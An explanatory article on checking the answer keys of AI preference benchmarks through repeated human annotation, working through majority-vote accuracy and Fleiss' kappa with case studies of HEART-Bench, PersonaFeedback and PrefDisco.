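# Validating a preference benchmark with repeated human annotation, majority-vote accuracy and Fleiss' kappa

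## How people check a preference benchmark, and what the two measures compute

A preference benchmark tests whether an AI model can pick the response that people, or one described user, would prefer. Each item has a request and two or more candidate responses. The developers count one response as correct (the key) and the others as wrong (the distractors). A model's score is the share of items on which it picks the key.

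Many of these benchmarks test reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. AI developers train chatbots to get high scores from a reward model, so the chatbot can pick up the reward model's mistakes. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt and two responses, which the reward model scores separately. The item counts as a win if the response labeled as better gets the higher score, so guessing would win 50% of the time. Other benchmarks test predictions about a single person. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 11 invented characters 1,000 autobiographical memories each and tests whether models can pick which of four reactions a character would choose in a given situation. Guessing would be right 25% of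 the time.

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model can lose a point for a correct answer. Developers therefore ask several people to label the items again. They usually report how often the new labels match the key as majority-vote accuracy, and how often the annotators match one another as Fleiss' kappa. A benchmark can score high on one measure and low on the other.

### Where a key comes from

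Human votes are the obvious source of preference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, describes a benchmark called PPE Preference that takes its 16,000 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. *Cheems* (2025) presents a Chinese benchmark with five responses per prompt, which different annotators compared three at a time. When their comparisons formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), an algorithm merged the responses into a tie. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether a model can tell when to leave a remembered preference out of its answer, used a stricter rule. Three annotators labelled each item without seeing the developers' own labels, and the developers kept only the items on which all three agreed. This gives a clean answer key but excludes the cases on which people disagree.

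Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older preference test sets tops out somewhere between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagreed with each other. For much of RewardBench, they therefore determined the correct answer by how they constructed each pair instead of by vote. For example, the correct answer might be working code and the wrong one the same code with a bug. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, similarly pairs a strong model's answer with a copy that contains a deliberate error, sometimes made by changing a single word.

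A model can also choose which response counts as correct. GPT-4 did so for some RewardBench prompts, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) objects that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

All these routes produce some wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of them preference benchmarks, and looked for items on which stronger models were more likely to reject the key. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 judged the items using assessments from several strong models, so its verdicts are approximate. One keyed response, on business etiquette in Japan, included the advice that women should take the lead in meetings.

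Land and Bikel traced some of the errors to the construction rules. In RM-Bench, a deliberately short key can be paired with a long, detailed distractor, and a reader may mind the missing detail more than the planted error. Other errors came from older data sets that were reused without correction. Some items had no single best answer, for instance because two options were identical. Even when a key satisfies its construction rule, whether people prefer it has to be tested.

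### Checking the key, step by step

The check starts with a sample because relabelling every item several times is expensive. Peng and colleagues drew two items from each combination of character and life stage, for a total of 176 out of 673. A sample spread this way can be used to estimate how many keys are wrong overall. A sample of suspicious items, such as those that Land and Bikel's test flagged, would turn up more wrong keys for the same effort but would overstate the benchmark's overall error rate.

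Next the team trains its annotators on items outside the sample, because discussing an item in training would show them what the developers think of it. Some teams add an entrance test. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images, candidates had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, by a binomial calculation. Papers rarely report annotator training. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to go through 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025, and found training mentioned for 18.7% of them, against 90.4% for recruitment. Some of the other teams presumably trained their annotators too, but readers can't tell which.

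The team then hides the key and shuffles the options. Without shuffling, an annotator who tends to tick the first option would look accurate whenever the key came first. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark on judging multi-episode drama, took the usual precautions: five raters from outside the author team judged each pair, in random order and without knowing which model had written which version. The raters could also answer "hard to distinguish". Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, similarly recommend an "I don't know" label so that people don't force a doubtful case into a category where it doesn't belong.

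Each annotator works alone and gets no feedback, but full independence is hard to secure. In a separate study for HEART-Bench, four psychology students labelled 150 items using the same information that the models receive. Every distractor in that benchmark is the correct answer for another character, so a student could in principle rule out an option after seeing it as the likely answer to another item. Peng and colleagues concede that this may have raised the students' scores slightly.

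The team then compares the labels with the key. In the audit of 176 HEART-Bench items, all three experts chose the keyed response on 157 items, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. The last step is adjudication, in which another reviewer decides the items where annotators disagreed. In this audit, a fourth expert reviewed the 19 split items and confirmed every key.

Adjudication deserves less weight than the votes before it, because the fourth expert compared the keyed response with the distractors, and it is easier to approve a response already marked as the key than to pick it out blind. If items go to the adjudicator only when annotators disagree with each other, an item on which they all choose the same distractor over the key will not be reviewed, even though it needs review most. No such item turned up in the HEART-Bench audit, but a careful protocol sends every mismatch with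 the key to review, even when the annotators are unanimous.

### What a round is for

Papers often report two or three rounds of annotation. "Round" can mean any of four different activities, and the numbers from one may be worthless as evidence for another.

A round of annotation may serve as training. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images as well as text, ran several pilot tasks and refined its instructions before the full annotation began. Boudoua and colleagues describe the full cycle, for which two passes are usually enough in their experience. At least two experts label 40 or 50 documents blind, the team calculates their agreement, the experts discuss their disagreements, someone revises the guidelines, and the same experts label again. Kappa in such a round tests the instructions. It gives little information about the finished benchmark's answer key, because the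 annotators have not yet seen the benchmark's items.

In a round of fresh independent labelling, annotators cast new votes without seeing earlier ones. Only this kind of round adds evidence about the answer key. The annotators and the items may each be new or the same as before, and a good report states which.

In a repair round, developers rewrite benchmark items. The benchmark in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model applies a user's preference only where the situation calls for it. Lu and colleagues prepared 200 pairs of situations for human checking and revised 107 of them before the two annotators saw them. The annotators' judgments therefore apply to the revised text, so Lu and colleagues report them separately from the 1,227 pairs on which they scored models.

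The remaining purpose is to settle disputes, by adjudication, by discussion until everyone agrees, or by a rule such as the algorithm in *Cheems*. This gives each item a final label but adds no information about agreement.

Kappa should come from the labels that annotators gave before any discussion. Once two annotators have talked, one may have persuaded the other, so their labels no longer count as two independent observations. Settling a dispute leaves one label per item, so agreement after that is always 100%, however much the annotators disagreed. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark on finding bugs in software, correctly calculates kappa from the initial labels. Three people each labelled 600 outputs to check the verdicts of an AI judge, giving 1,800 labels, and they split on 57 outputs, which were then settled by majority vote. The published counts imply that two randomly chosen annotators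 agreed 93.7% of the time before the vote.

Benchmarks like *BenchPreS* keep only the items on which every annotator agreed, so the original annotators' perfect agreement on those items doesn't show how clear they are. Measuring that would require showing the items to new annotators.

### Two ways to count correct answers

Mean annotator accuracy is the share of individual votes that match the key. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of items on which the panel's most common answer matches the key. For example, if five annotators judge each of six response pairs, and 5, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 of their votes match the key, then 18 of the 30 votes match and mean annotator accuracy is 60%. The majority matches the key on the first four pairs, so majority-vote accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

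In the HEART-Bench audit, 96.4% of individual expert votes matched the benchmark's labels, and the majority vote matched the label on 100% of items, as calculated from the published counts. If one of the three experts disagrees with a label, the first percentage falls but the second doesn't, because the other two still form a majority.

With two options and an odd number of annotators, one option always gets a majority. Otherwise votes can tie, and the rule for ties can greatly affect the reported accuracy. The four students who labelled 150 HEART-Bench items had a mean accuracy of 80.8%, and at least three of the four picked the key on 82.0% of the items. Peng and colleagues also report a looser count, in which the key needs more votes than any other single option and ties count as wrong. This adds 14 items on which two students chose the key and the other two chose different distractors,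 raising the figure to 91.3%. Another ten items ended in ties. Excluding them gives 137 of 140, or 97.9% (again a calculation from the published counts). Because the same votes can produce 82%, 91% or 98%, readers need to know the tie rule to interpret a paper's "majority-vote accuracy".

Ties are the worst problem for small panels with an even number of annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how far labels depend on the choice of annotators, examines 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so the expert "majority" on about half of them depends entirely on how ties are handled.

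### Why developers use several annotators

Majority voting pays off when annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of them picks the right response of two with probability 0.7. A panel of three gets an item right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The same sum gives 83.7% for five annotators and 87.4% for seven. Each extra pair of annotators adds less than the one before, which may be why panels of three and five are common.

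The gain from majority voting depends on annotators judging independently and being right more often than not. If an item is misleading, so that each annotator has only a 40% chance of judging it correctly, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three annotators and 31.7% with five. Real benchmarks contain both items on which people make random mistakes and items that mislead most people. Adding annotators makes the majority label more accurate on the first kind and less accurate on the second.

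### Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement flatters a panel. Two people who toss coins over two options will agree half the time. Joseph Fleiss, an American biostatistician, proposed in 1971 a measure for several annotators that subtracts this chance agreement. (Cohen's kappa, which also appears in benchmark papers, is a close relative for exactly two annotators.)

Let there be $N$ items with $n$ votes each, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of annotators who gave item $i$ the label $j$. Agreement on a single item is the share of all possible pairs of annotators who gave it the same label:

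$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

Observed agreement $\bar{P}$ is the average of $P_i$ over the items. For chance agreement, pool all the votes and let $p_j$ be the share that went to label $j$. Two votes drawn at random from this pool match with probability

$$P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

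$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means annotators agree as often as expected by chance. Kappa is negative when they agree less often than that.

Back to the six pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, let the key be option A every time.

| Pair | Votes for A (key) | Votes for B (distractor) | Majority matches key | Agreement $P_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
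| 1 | 5 | 0 | yes | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | yes | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | yes | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | yes | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | no | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | no | 1.0 |

Five annotators form ten possible pairs. On the third item, the four who chose A form six agreeing pairs and the lone dissenter forms none, hence 0.6. The six values average 0.767. Option A has 60% of all votes and option B has 40%, so chance agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and

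$$\kappa = \frac{0.767 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.51$$

Shuffling the options would change this a little. If A and B each ended up with half the votes, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.53.

All five annotators rejected the key on the last pair, but the pair still counts as perfect agreement in kappa because the formula doesn't use the key. Removing the pair raises majority-vote accuracy from 67% to 80% but lowers kappa from 0.51 to 0.31. Kappa falls because the unanimous vote had raised observed agreement and, by adding votes for the less popular option, lowered chance agreement. If a developer declared B the correct answer to all six pairs, kappa would stay at 0.51 while majority-vote accuracy dropped to 2/6. High kappa shows that annotators agree with one another, but they may still disagree with the developers' key.

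In one pair in six, no annotator chose the answer marked correct in the key. This share is the benchmark's difficulty floor. Such a pair may be very hard or its key may be wrong, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

### What kappa implies about accuracy, and the words for it

Kappa and accuracy are related under the assumption that made majority voting work, which is that annotators err independently and each is right with probability $p$ on every two-option item. Suppose also that shuffling splits the votes evenly between A and B. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the formula reduces to $\kappa = (2p-1)^2$. At $p = 0.7$, kappa is 0.16, which looks very low, even though the majority vote of five such annotators is right on 83.7% of items.

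The formula can also help test whether annotators' errors are independent. The six pairs had a mean accuracy of 60%, for which independent errors would predict a kappa of 0.04, but the actual kappa was 0.51. The mistakes were concentrated in a few pairs, and the table shows that nine of the twelve votes against the key fell on the last two. More annotators of the same sort would probably not change the majority vote on those two pairs.

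The HEART-Bench results are different. With four options and the students' mean accuracy of 80.8%, independent errors spread evenly over the distractors would give a kappa of about 0.55 (calculated from the published accuracy). Peng and colleagues report 0.56. If errors were independent, three or more students would also choose the correct answer on 83.1% of items, and the observed share was 82.0%. Other patterns of error could produce similar figures, but the simplest reading is that the students mostly made mistakes on different items, in which case pooling their votes helps.

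Most papers skip such comparisons and describe the kappa value with a word. The words come from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977: up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark on personalised reasoning, describes its kappa of 0.463 as moderate. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for the cut-offs, and later writers apply them loosely. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) calls 0.76 substantial but calls both 0.56 and 0.63 moderate, although 0.63 is substantial on the scale. Boudoua and colleagues instead treat 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as the recommended minimum.

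No single set of cut-offs could suit every benchmark, because kappa depends on the format of the items as well as on the annotators. Annotators who are independently right 80.8% of the time have a kappa of about 0.55 on four-option items and 0.38 on two-option items, so the same people would be rated "moderate" on one test and "fair" on the other. Kappa can even drop to zero when annotators agree almost perfectly, if one label dominates, as happened on one of the questions Lu and colleagues asked their annotators. On two-option items with independent errors, a kappa of 0.8 requires each annotator to be right about 95% of the time, which is hard to achieve when the questions are about taste.

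## PersonaFeedback and the use of kappa to grade difficulty

Developers normally calculate kappa over a whole set of labels. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used it on individual items, to decide whether to keep each one and to grade its difficulty. The benchmark has 8,298 items. Each has a profile of an invented person, a question that person might ask and two responses, and the model has to pick the response that suits the person better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

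### Making the pairs

Tao and colleagues started from the profiles of 20 real people, expanded them into 1,700 invented ones and picked 200 by hand for the benchmark. For 4,457 items, a language model wrote a question for a specific profile. The other 3,841 items use questions from a Chinese collection of chatbot conversations, matched to suitable profiles.

A model then answered each question three times: with the relevant parts of the profile, with 80% of the profile hidden, and with no profile. Nine evaluators read the profile, imagined being the person it described, and chose the most helpful and personalized answer. Their instructions warned against answers that forced in details from the profile. The majority's choice became the correct answer for that question.

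For the "easy" items, Tao and colleagues paired this winning answer with one that was more general or didn't match the person. In one item, the person asks what to consider for better health. The winning answer recommends warming up before the morning exercise in the park, and the other recommends planning the day's tasks.

For the other items, four models rewrote the answers into a pool of versions of similar quality. Tao and colleagues drew two versions at random, and nine evaluators voted again. Pairs with a kappa above 0.6 became "medium" and pairs between 0.4 and 0.6 became "hard". Tao and colleagues excluded pairs at 0.4 or below. This left 2,988 medium and 2,692 hard items, in addition to 2,618 easy ones.

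### Can one pair have a kappa?

Fleiss' kappa needs many items because it estimates chance agreement from the share of each label across all of them, according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures. With a single pair, both observed and chance agreement would have to be calculated from the same nine votes.

Suppose $n$ evaluators vote, $a$ of them for the first response and $b$ for the second, and let $S = a^2 + b^2$. Then observed agreement and chance agreement are

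$$P = \frac{S-n}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \frac{S}{n^2}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$P - P_e = -\frac{n^2-S}{n^2(n-1)}, \qquad 1 - P_e = \frac{n^2-S}{n^2}$$

and when the first of these is divided by the second, $S$ cancels:

$$\kappa = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

With nine evaluators, a pair's kappa is $-1/8$ whether they split 8–1 or 5–4. If they are unanimous, $S$ equals $n^2$ and the formula gives zero divided by zero. No pair could score above 0.4, so the benchmark would have no medium or hard items, which means Tao and colleagues must have calculated something else.

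The simplest fix is to set chance agreement at one half, the level expected if evaluators chose between the two options at random. Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger proposed such a coefficient in 1981. For two options it reduces to $\kappa = 2P - 1$, which does depend on the split. The values below are calculated from the two formulas and do not come from Tao and colleagues.

| Vote | Observed agreement | Kappa, chance taken from the pair's own votes | Kappa, chance fixed at one half | Tier if chance is one half |
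|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 | medium |
| 8–1 | 0.78 | −0.125 | 0.56 | hard |
| 7–2 | 0.61 | −0.125 | 0.22 | excluded |
| 6–3 | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.00 | excluded |
| 5–4 | 0.44 | −0.125 | −0.11 | excluded |

On this reading, "medium" means that the evaluators were unanimous and "hard" means that exactly one dissented. If only seven of the nine evaluators preferred a response, agreement would be too low for the item to enter the benchmark. With nine voters and two options, the cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 can only separate these few cases, although they look like points on a continuous scale.

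Calculating chance agreement from all the votes in the data set would produce nearly the same tiers. If the developers shuffled the responses, each position would get about half the votes. Even without shuffling, an 8–1 vote has a kappa above 0.4 until roughly 75% of all votes go to one position. The kappa for a 7–2 vote cannot exceed 0.22, because chance agreement between two options is at least one half.

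It is unclear whether Tao and colleagues did either of these things, because they write only that they used Fleiss' kappa to calculate the evaluators' consistency. They give no formula for a single pair, no vote counts and no overall kappa. They might have calculated kappa for batches of pairs, such as all the pairs for one profile, and graded each batch as a whole. A pair with a 5–4 vote could then be graded medium because the evaluators clearly agreed on the other pairs in its batch. However, they describe excluding and classifying answer pairs, which fits a separate calculation for each pair better. Publishing the nine votes for every item would resolve the uncertainty.

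### Testing a key against the votes that made it

Tao and colleagues took the key from the majority vote, however they calculated kappa. Majority-vote accuracy is therefore 100% by definition, and the difficulty floor is zero. No panel can unanimously reject an item's key, because the developers would have made the other response the key. If all nine evaluators overlooked the same line in a profile, the pair would enter the benchmark as a medium item with perfect agreement.

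Mean annotator accuracy is no better as a test. If chance agreement was one half, the evaluators matched the key on 100% of votes in the medium tier and 89% in the hard tier, but, as with *BenchPreS*, those figures simply follow from the filter. New evaluators would probably do worse, since some pairs will have passed the filter by luck. To gauge the size of this effect, suppose that, before the vote, the share of possible evaluators who preferred a given response was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A new evaluator would then match the key on 91% of medium items and 82% of hard ones, and the filter would have removed 60% of the pairs and left two tiers of equal size. The real tiers are close to equal, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't confirm it. Tao and colleagues don't report how many pairs they removed.

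An invented person has no real preferences to check, so a vote among careful readers seems to be the best available standard. Even so, the answer key records only what nine particular readers thought the person would like.

The experiments with models give some outside support for the keys. Models that saw the profile consistently did better than models that saw only the question and the responses, and the profile wouldn't have helped if the keys had been arbitrary. The evidence is limited, however, because models and evaluators could share a bias towards responses that mention more of the profile.

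The developers could also have tested some of their answer keys more directly. In one of their published prompts, they ask a model to make an answer less personal or less helpful without changing its length. When an answer was paired with its own degraded version, they knew before anyone voted which one was supposed to win. Tao and colleagues don't report how often the evaluators chose the intended winner in these pairs, which would have been an independent test of the keys.

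The model results are hard to interpret without a separate human score. In the original 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 came first with 80.0% overall, and no model scored above 71.5% on the hard items of either question type. Those models are now outdated, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Tao and colleagues took the low scores as evidence that models had room to improve on a tier where "even human evaluators may find the distinctions challenging". But the published figures don't show whether the hard items had only one dissenter each, in which case the evaluators found them fairly clear, or whether fresh evaluators would also have scored in the seventies, in which case the models were already close to human level.

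Another problem with the fall in scores from easy to medium items is that the two tiers differ in more than agreement. Tao and colleagues ran a reward model that scores verbosity separately. On items with questions written for one profile, it rated the key as wordier than the distractor in 84% of easy pairs, 70% of medium pairs and 61% of hard pairs. A model that favored wordier answers could do well on the easy tier without using the profile. The step from medium to hard is a cleaner comparison because both tiers came from the same pool of rewritten answers.

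### What filtering by agreement gains and loses

The statistical case for filtering is good. Suppose that 70% of all possible evaluators would prefer response A. A majority of nine independent evaluators picks A 90.1% of the time, so about one key in ten would be wrong. If the developers keep only pairs with at most one dissenter, about 0.2% of the remaining keys are wrong. The filter also removes most pairs that have no real difference, since only 3.9% of them would pass if all nine evaluators chose by coin toss. But it also discards about 80% of the pairs with a 70–30 preference.

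The case for filtering is stronger when evaluators judge on behalf of a described person, because their own tastes aren't supposed to count. If nine people read the same profile and split 5–4, the profile may not contain enough information to answer the question, and it would be unfair to penalize a model for choosing the less popular response.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, make a related case for filtering benchmarks in which an AI judge compares two models' responses. They found that the judge tends to name a clear winner even where people disagree. This penalises a model that asks for clarification of a vague request, although some people would prefer that response. They propose finding and removing such divisive items.

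Their analysis of why people disagree also contains the best argument for keeping some of these items. In two sets of human preference labels, more than 30% of the examples showed diverging preferences, and over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request. One of the sets was HelpSteer2, whose original public release had left out the examples with high disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues restored them and sorted the causes, verbosity played a part in 44% of the disagreements and format in 32%, compared with 24% for errors in the responses. (One disagreement could have several causes.)

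Those annotators were giving their own preferences, so the percentages don't apply directly to evaluators who are imagining someone else's. But a personalised assistant has to work out how much detail a person wants and in what form. A benchmark that keeps only near-unanimous pairs will favour obvious matches, such as a response that names the person's neighbourhood or hobby.

One of the published hard items requires a closer judgment between two responses to a person who asks how to stay healthy with a busy schedule. The key builds on training at 5:30 in the morning, an Apple Watch and a favourite tapas restaurant. The distractor builds on morning runs, a café near the hotel and healthy snacks in airport lounges. Both responses are personal, so the evaluator has to decide which details of the person's life matter more for the question. If two or three evaluators had chosen the distractor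 because of a detail that the others had missed, a filter that allows only one dissenter would have removed the pair. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish such an item from a pair with no right answer.

Research on a different task suggests that removing disputed items can also hide how models fail. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. Models made more errors on comments that divided the annotators. Some of this is expected because a single vote decides a 2–1 label, which may be wrong. The kinds of error are more informative because they differed between models with fairly similar overall scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra too often flagged material such as religious advice on modesty, while smaller models trained for the task missed implicit sexism. Bazaid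 and Zubiaga give religious rules about women's dress as an example of what annotators may dispute. A test set of unanimous comments would probably contain fewer of these cases and make the two kinds of model look more alike.

Developers can avoid the choice by keeping the disputed items and scoring them differently. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for models that handle several media, splits its data by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for missing labels. It calculates alpha for each type of question over many items, which avoids the problem of a coefficient for one item. Alpha was 0.81 for whether content is political, which went into the "agree" part, and 0.48 for whether content is intolerant, which went into the "disagree" part. In the "disagree" part, a model scores best if its stated probabilities match the annotators' votes, such as 60%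 "intolerant" when three of five annotators chose that label.

In PersonaFeedback, a 6–3 pair could stay in the benchmark on the same terms, and a model would get the best score by giving the more popular response a probability of 67%. With nine votes, the standard error of that share is about 16 percentage points, so scores would have to be averaged over many pairs to mean much.

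## PrefDisco and the two meanings of majority-vote accuracy

Most papers publish an average instead of the annotators' votes on each item, so readers have to work out from the average's name what the developers compared. This is hard for *PrefDisco*, which reports that its annotators had an accuracy of 61.5% "against the majority vote", a figure that is impossible if the phrase is taken literally.

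### What the students judged

PrefDisco tests whether a model can find out which of a user's preferences matter for a task and adapt its answer to them. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Personalized Reasoning*. They later renamed the paper after the benchmark and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Both versions give the same validation figures.

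Each test combines a problem from an older benchmark with an invented user. The model may ask a simulated user up to five questions before it responds to the problem. GPT-4.1 then grades the response on each attribute that is supposed to matter to this user for this problem, such as depth of explanation. The score is a weighted average of the grades.

One invented user, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi with a list of 23 attributes, needs help with a percentage problem about a school party. A correct step-by-step solution scored only 2.82 out of 5, partly because it had no diagrams or gardening analogies. If gardening analogies don't matter for this problem, the model shouldn't have lost points for omitting them. The scores therefore depend on which attributes a language model chose.

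To check that choice, Li and colleagues recruited three graduate students in computer science. The students first trained on other examples and learned a strict definition, under which an attribute is relevant only if it could fundamentally change the reasoning strategy or the style of explanation, not just the wording. They then saw two scenarios from each of the ten older benchmarks, with 20 attributes per scenario in random order. The language model had classified ten of these as relevant and ten as irrelevant. For each attribute, the students marked yes or no for whether it was relevant for personalising a response to the task, which gave 400 answers per student and 1,200 in all.

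This is a reasonable design for one step of the construction, though the students did not check the weights or GPT-4.1's grades. The pre-selected labels serve as the answer key, and because half of them are "relevant", random guessing would match the key 50% of the time.

Li and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463 and an average accuracy of 61.5%, and conclude that the annotations were "generally consistent with the collective judgment".

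### The key or the panel's own majority

"Accuracy against the majority vote" can refer to two comparisons. In PrefDisco, majority-vote accuracy would be the share of the 400 attributes on which at least two students agreed with the language model's classification. Agreement with the panel's own majority compares each annotator's vote with the majority vote of the panel, including that annotator, and doesn't use the model's classifications.

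In the six response pairs used earlier to explain kappa, majority-vote accuracy was 67%, but 26 of the 30 votes matched the panel's majority for their pair, so agreement with the majority was 87%. Swapping the key in every pair would reduce majority-vote accuracy to 33% and leave agreement with the majority at 87%, so that agreement is no evidence that the key is right.

Li and colleagues' wording describes agreement with the panel's own majority. With three annotators and two labels, every item ends in a 3–0 or a 2–1 vote. All three votes match the majority in the first case and two of the three in the second. If $u$ is the share of unanimous items, agreement with the majority is

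$$A = u + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-u) = \frac{2+u}{3}$$

This cannot be less than two thirds. Even if the students had split on all 400 attributes, 800 of the 1,200 votes would have matched the majority, whereas 61.5% is only 738 votes. (With five annotators the minimum would be 60%, so the figure would be possible, though very low.)

The kappa shows what the figure should have been. On a unanimous item every pair of annotators agrees, and on a 2–1 item one pair in three does, so observed agreement is $(1+2u)/3$. If "yes" and "no" each received half the votes, chance agreement is 0.5 and the formula for kappa becomes

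$$\kappa = \frac{4u-1}{3}, \qquad u = \frac{3\kappa+1}{4}$$

For a kappa of 0.463, this gives unanimous votes on 59.7% of the items, or about 239 of the 400, and 86.6% agreement with the majority. These figures are calculated from the published kappa, and they are minimums. If one answer was more common, chance agreement was higher, and the students must have been unanimous more often to reach the same kappa. With the votes split 70–30, 66% of the items would have been unanimous and agreement with the majority would have been 89%.

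Substituting the expression for $u$ into the one for $A$ gives

$$A = \frac{3+\kappa}{4}$$

so with balanced labels, agreement with the majority is just kappa on another scale. It starts at 75% for three people who toss coins, because each of them helps to make the majority. A figure of 87% may sound much better than a kappa of 0.463, but it is the same result. Even a correct figure for agreement with the majority would therefore have added almost nothing to the validation.

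### What the 61.5% could be

Appendix B of *PrefDisco* has the fullest account of the study but does not resolve the problem. Li and colleagues write there that they compared the annotations with "a majority vote outcome" for each attribute and scenario. Unanswered questions are an unlikely explanation, since the students had to submit all 20 judgments before moving to the next scenario.

PrefDisco may have compared each student with the other two. Those two often disagree, so the result would depend on how the calculation treats ties. It may instead have compared the students with the pre-selected labels. The main text gives only "61.5% accuracy against majority voting", without saying whose accuracy it is, so the figure could even be the language model's accuracy when judged by the students' majority. The table compares these possibilities, using values calculated from the published kappa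 and assuming equal numbers of "yes" and "no" votes.

| Comparison | Value if kappa is 0.463 | Could it be 61.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Each student with the panel's majority | 87% | No |
| Each student with the other two, ties count as misses | 60% | Yes, if one answer got about 60% of the votes |
| Each student with the other two, ties count as half | 73% | No |
| Each student with the other two, ties left out | 82% | No |
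| Each student with the pre-selected labels | anywhere from 13% to 87% | Yes |
| Panel's majority with the pre-selected labels | anywhere from 0% to 100% | Yes |

The 60% in the second row is close to the published figure, but it may not explain it. If ties count as misses, a student can score only on unanimous attributes, so all three students get the same score and there is no need for an "average annotator accuracy". The published figure could also be a miscalculation or a misprint. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell, so settling the question would require the votes themselves.

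If 61.5% is the share of individual votes that matched the pre-selected labels, the students did only somewhat better than chance at reproducing the language model's choices. Majority-vote accuracy would then be between 48% and 75%, and all three students would have rejected the pre-selected label on between 12% and 25% of the attributes (calculated from the published figures, again assuming balanced votes). That would be a serious problem for the benchmark. If 61.5% instead measures how often the students agreed with one another, the paper does not compare the students' votes with the labels they were recruited to check.

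Either way, it is unclear how far to trust scores that depend on the list of attributes. Li and colleagues tested 21 models on ten tasks and found that in 61 of the 210 combinations, models that could ask questions gave answers that fitted the user worse than generic answers did. The same list applied to both kinds of answer, so errors in it would not automatically favour the generic ones. But if the list left out something that mattered, a model that asked about it would get no credit.

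### Is moderate agreement good enough for subjective judgments?

Li and colleagues argue that a kappa of 0.463 is acceptable because relevance is subjective, and cite three earlier papers in support. Their argument has some merit. If the students' errors were independent, the majority could be right on 93% of the attributes despite a kappa of 0.46. A moderate kappa can also come from legitimate differences of opinion, such as the disagreements about style that Zhang and colleagues found in preference data.

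This argument explains why agreement was low, but it gives no reason to think the key is right. And if people can reasonably disagree about whether an attribute matters, the benchmark's yes-or-no list is a poor basis for deducting points. A kappa of 0.463 means the students may have split on as many as 40% of the attributes.

One of the three papers that Li and colleagues cite is more useful as a model for validation than as a precedent for accepting a moderate kappa. In *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference*, Budur, Özçelik and colleagues (2020) used machine translation to turn English sentence pairs into Turkish. Each pair had a label for whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Five bilingual speakers checked whether each label still held after translation. Individual judgments were consistent with the original label 90.7%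 of the time, and the majority's judgment 96.7%. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.78. The paper also reports an alpha of 0.47, which looks like a precedent for PrefDisco's kappa, but it was for grades of translation quality from 1 to 5. Budur and colleagues also inspected all 49 pairs with inconsistent labels and found that poor translation was the leading cause. Readers can accept the moderate alpha because the paper separately reports how often the labels still held after translation.

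In *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024), a study of empathy and storytelling, two experts rated 12 narrative elements in 50 stories. The paper also appeals to subjectivity, defending its low alphas by citing earlier subjective tasks, but it leaves elements with an alpha below 0.2 out of the later analysis. PrefDisco's developers could similarly have calculated kappa for each type of attribute and dropped the types on which the students could not agree.

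*ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in online arguments, goes further and tests the appeal to subjectivity. Students labelled comments as stories or non-stories with a kappa of 0.40. When the researchers grouped the students by how often they agreed, kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. They interpret this as a sign that the groups had different views of what a story is. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because grouping people who happen to agree raises kappa within the groups even if the disagreements are random. A fairer test would form the groups using half of the comments and calculate kappa on the other half. Three annotators are too few for this analysis, but the kappa for each pair of students would at least have shown whether one of them often disagreed with the other two.

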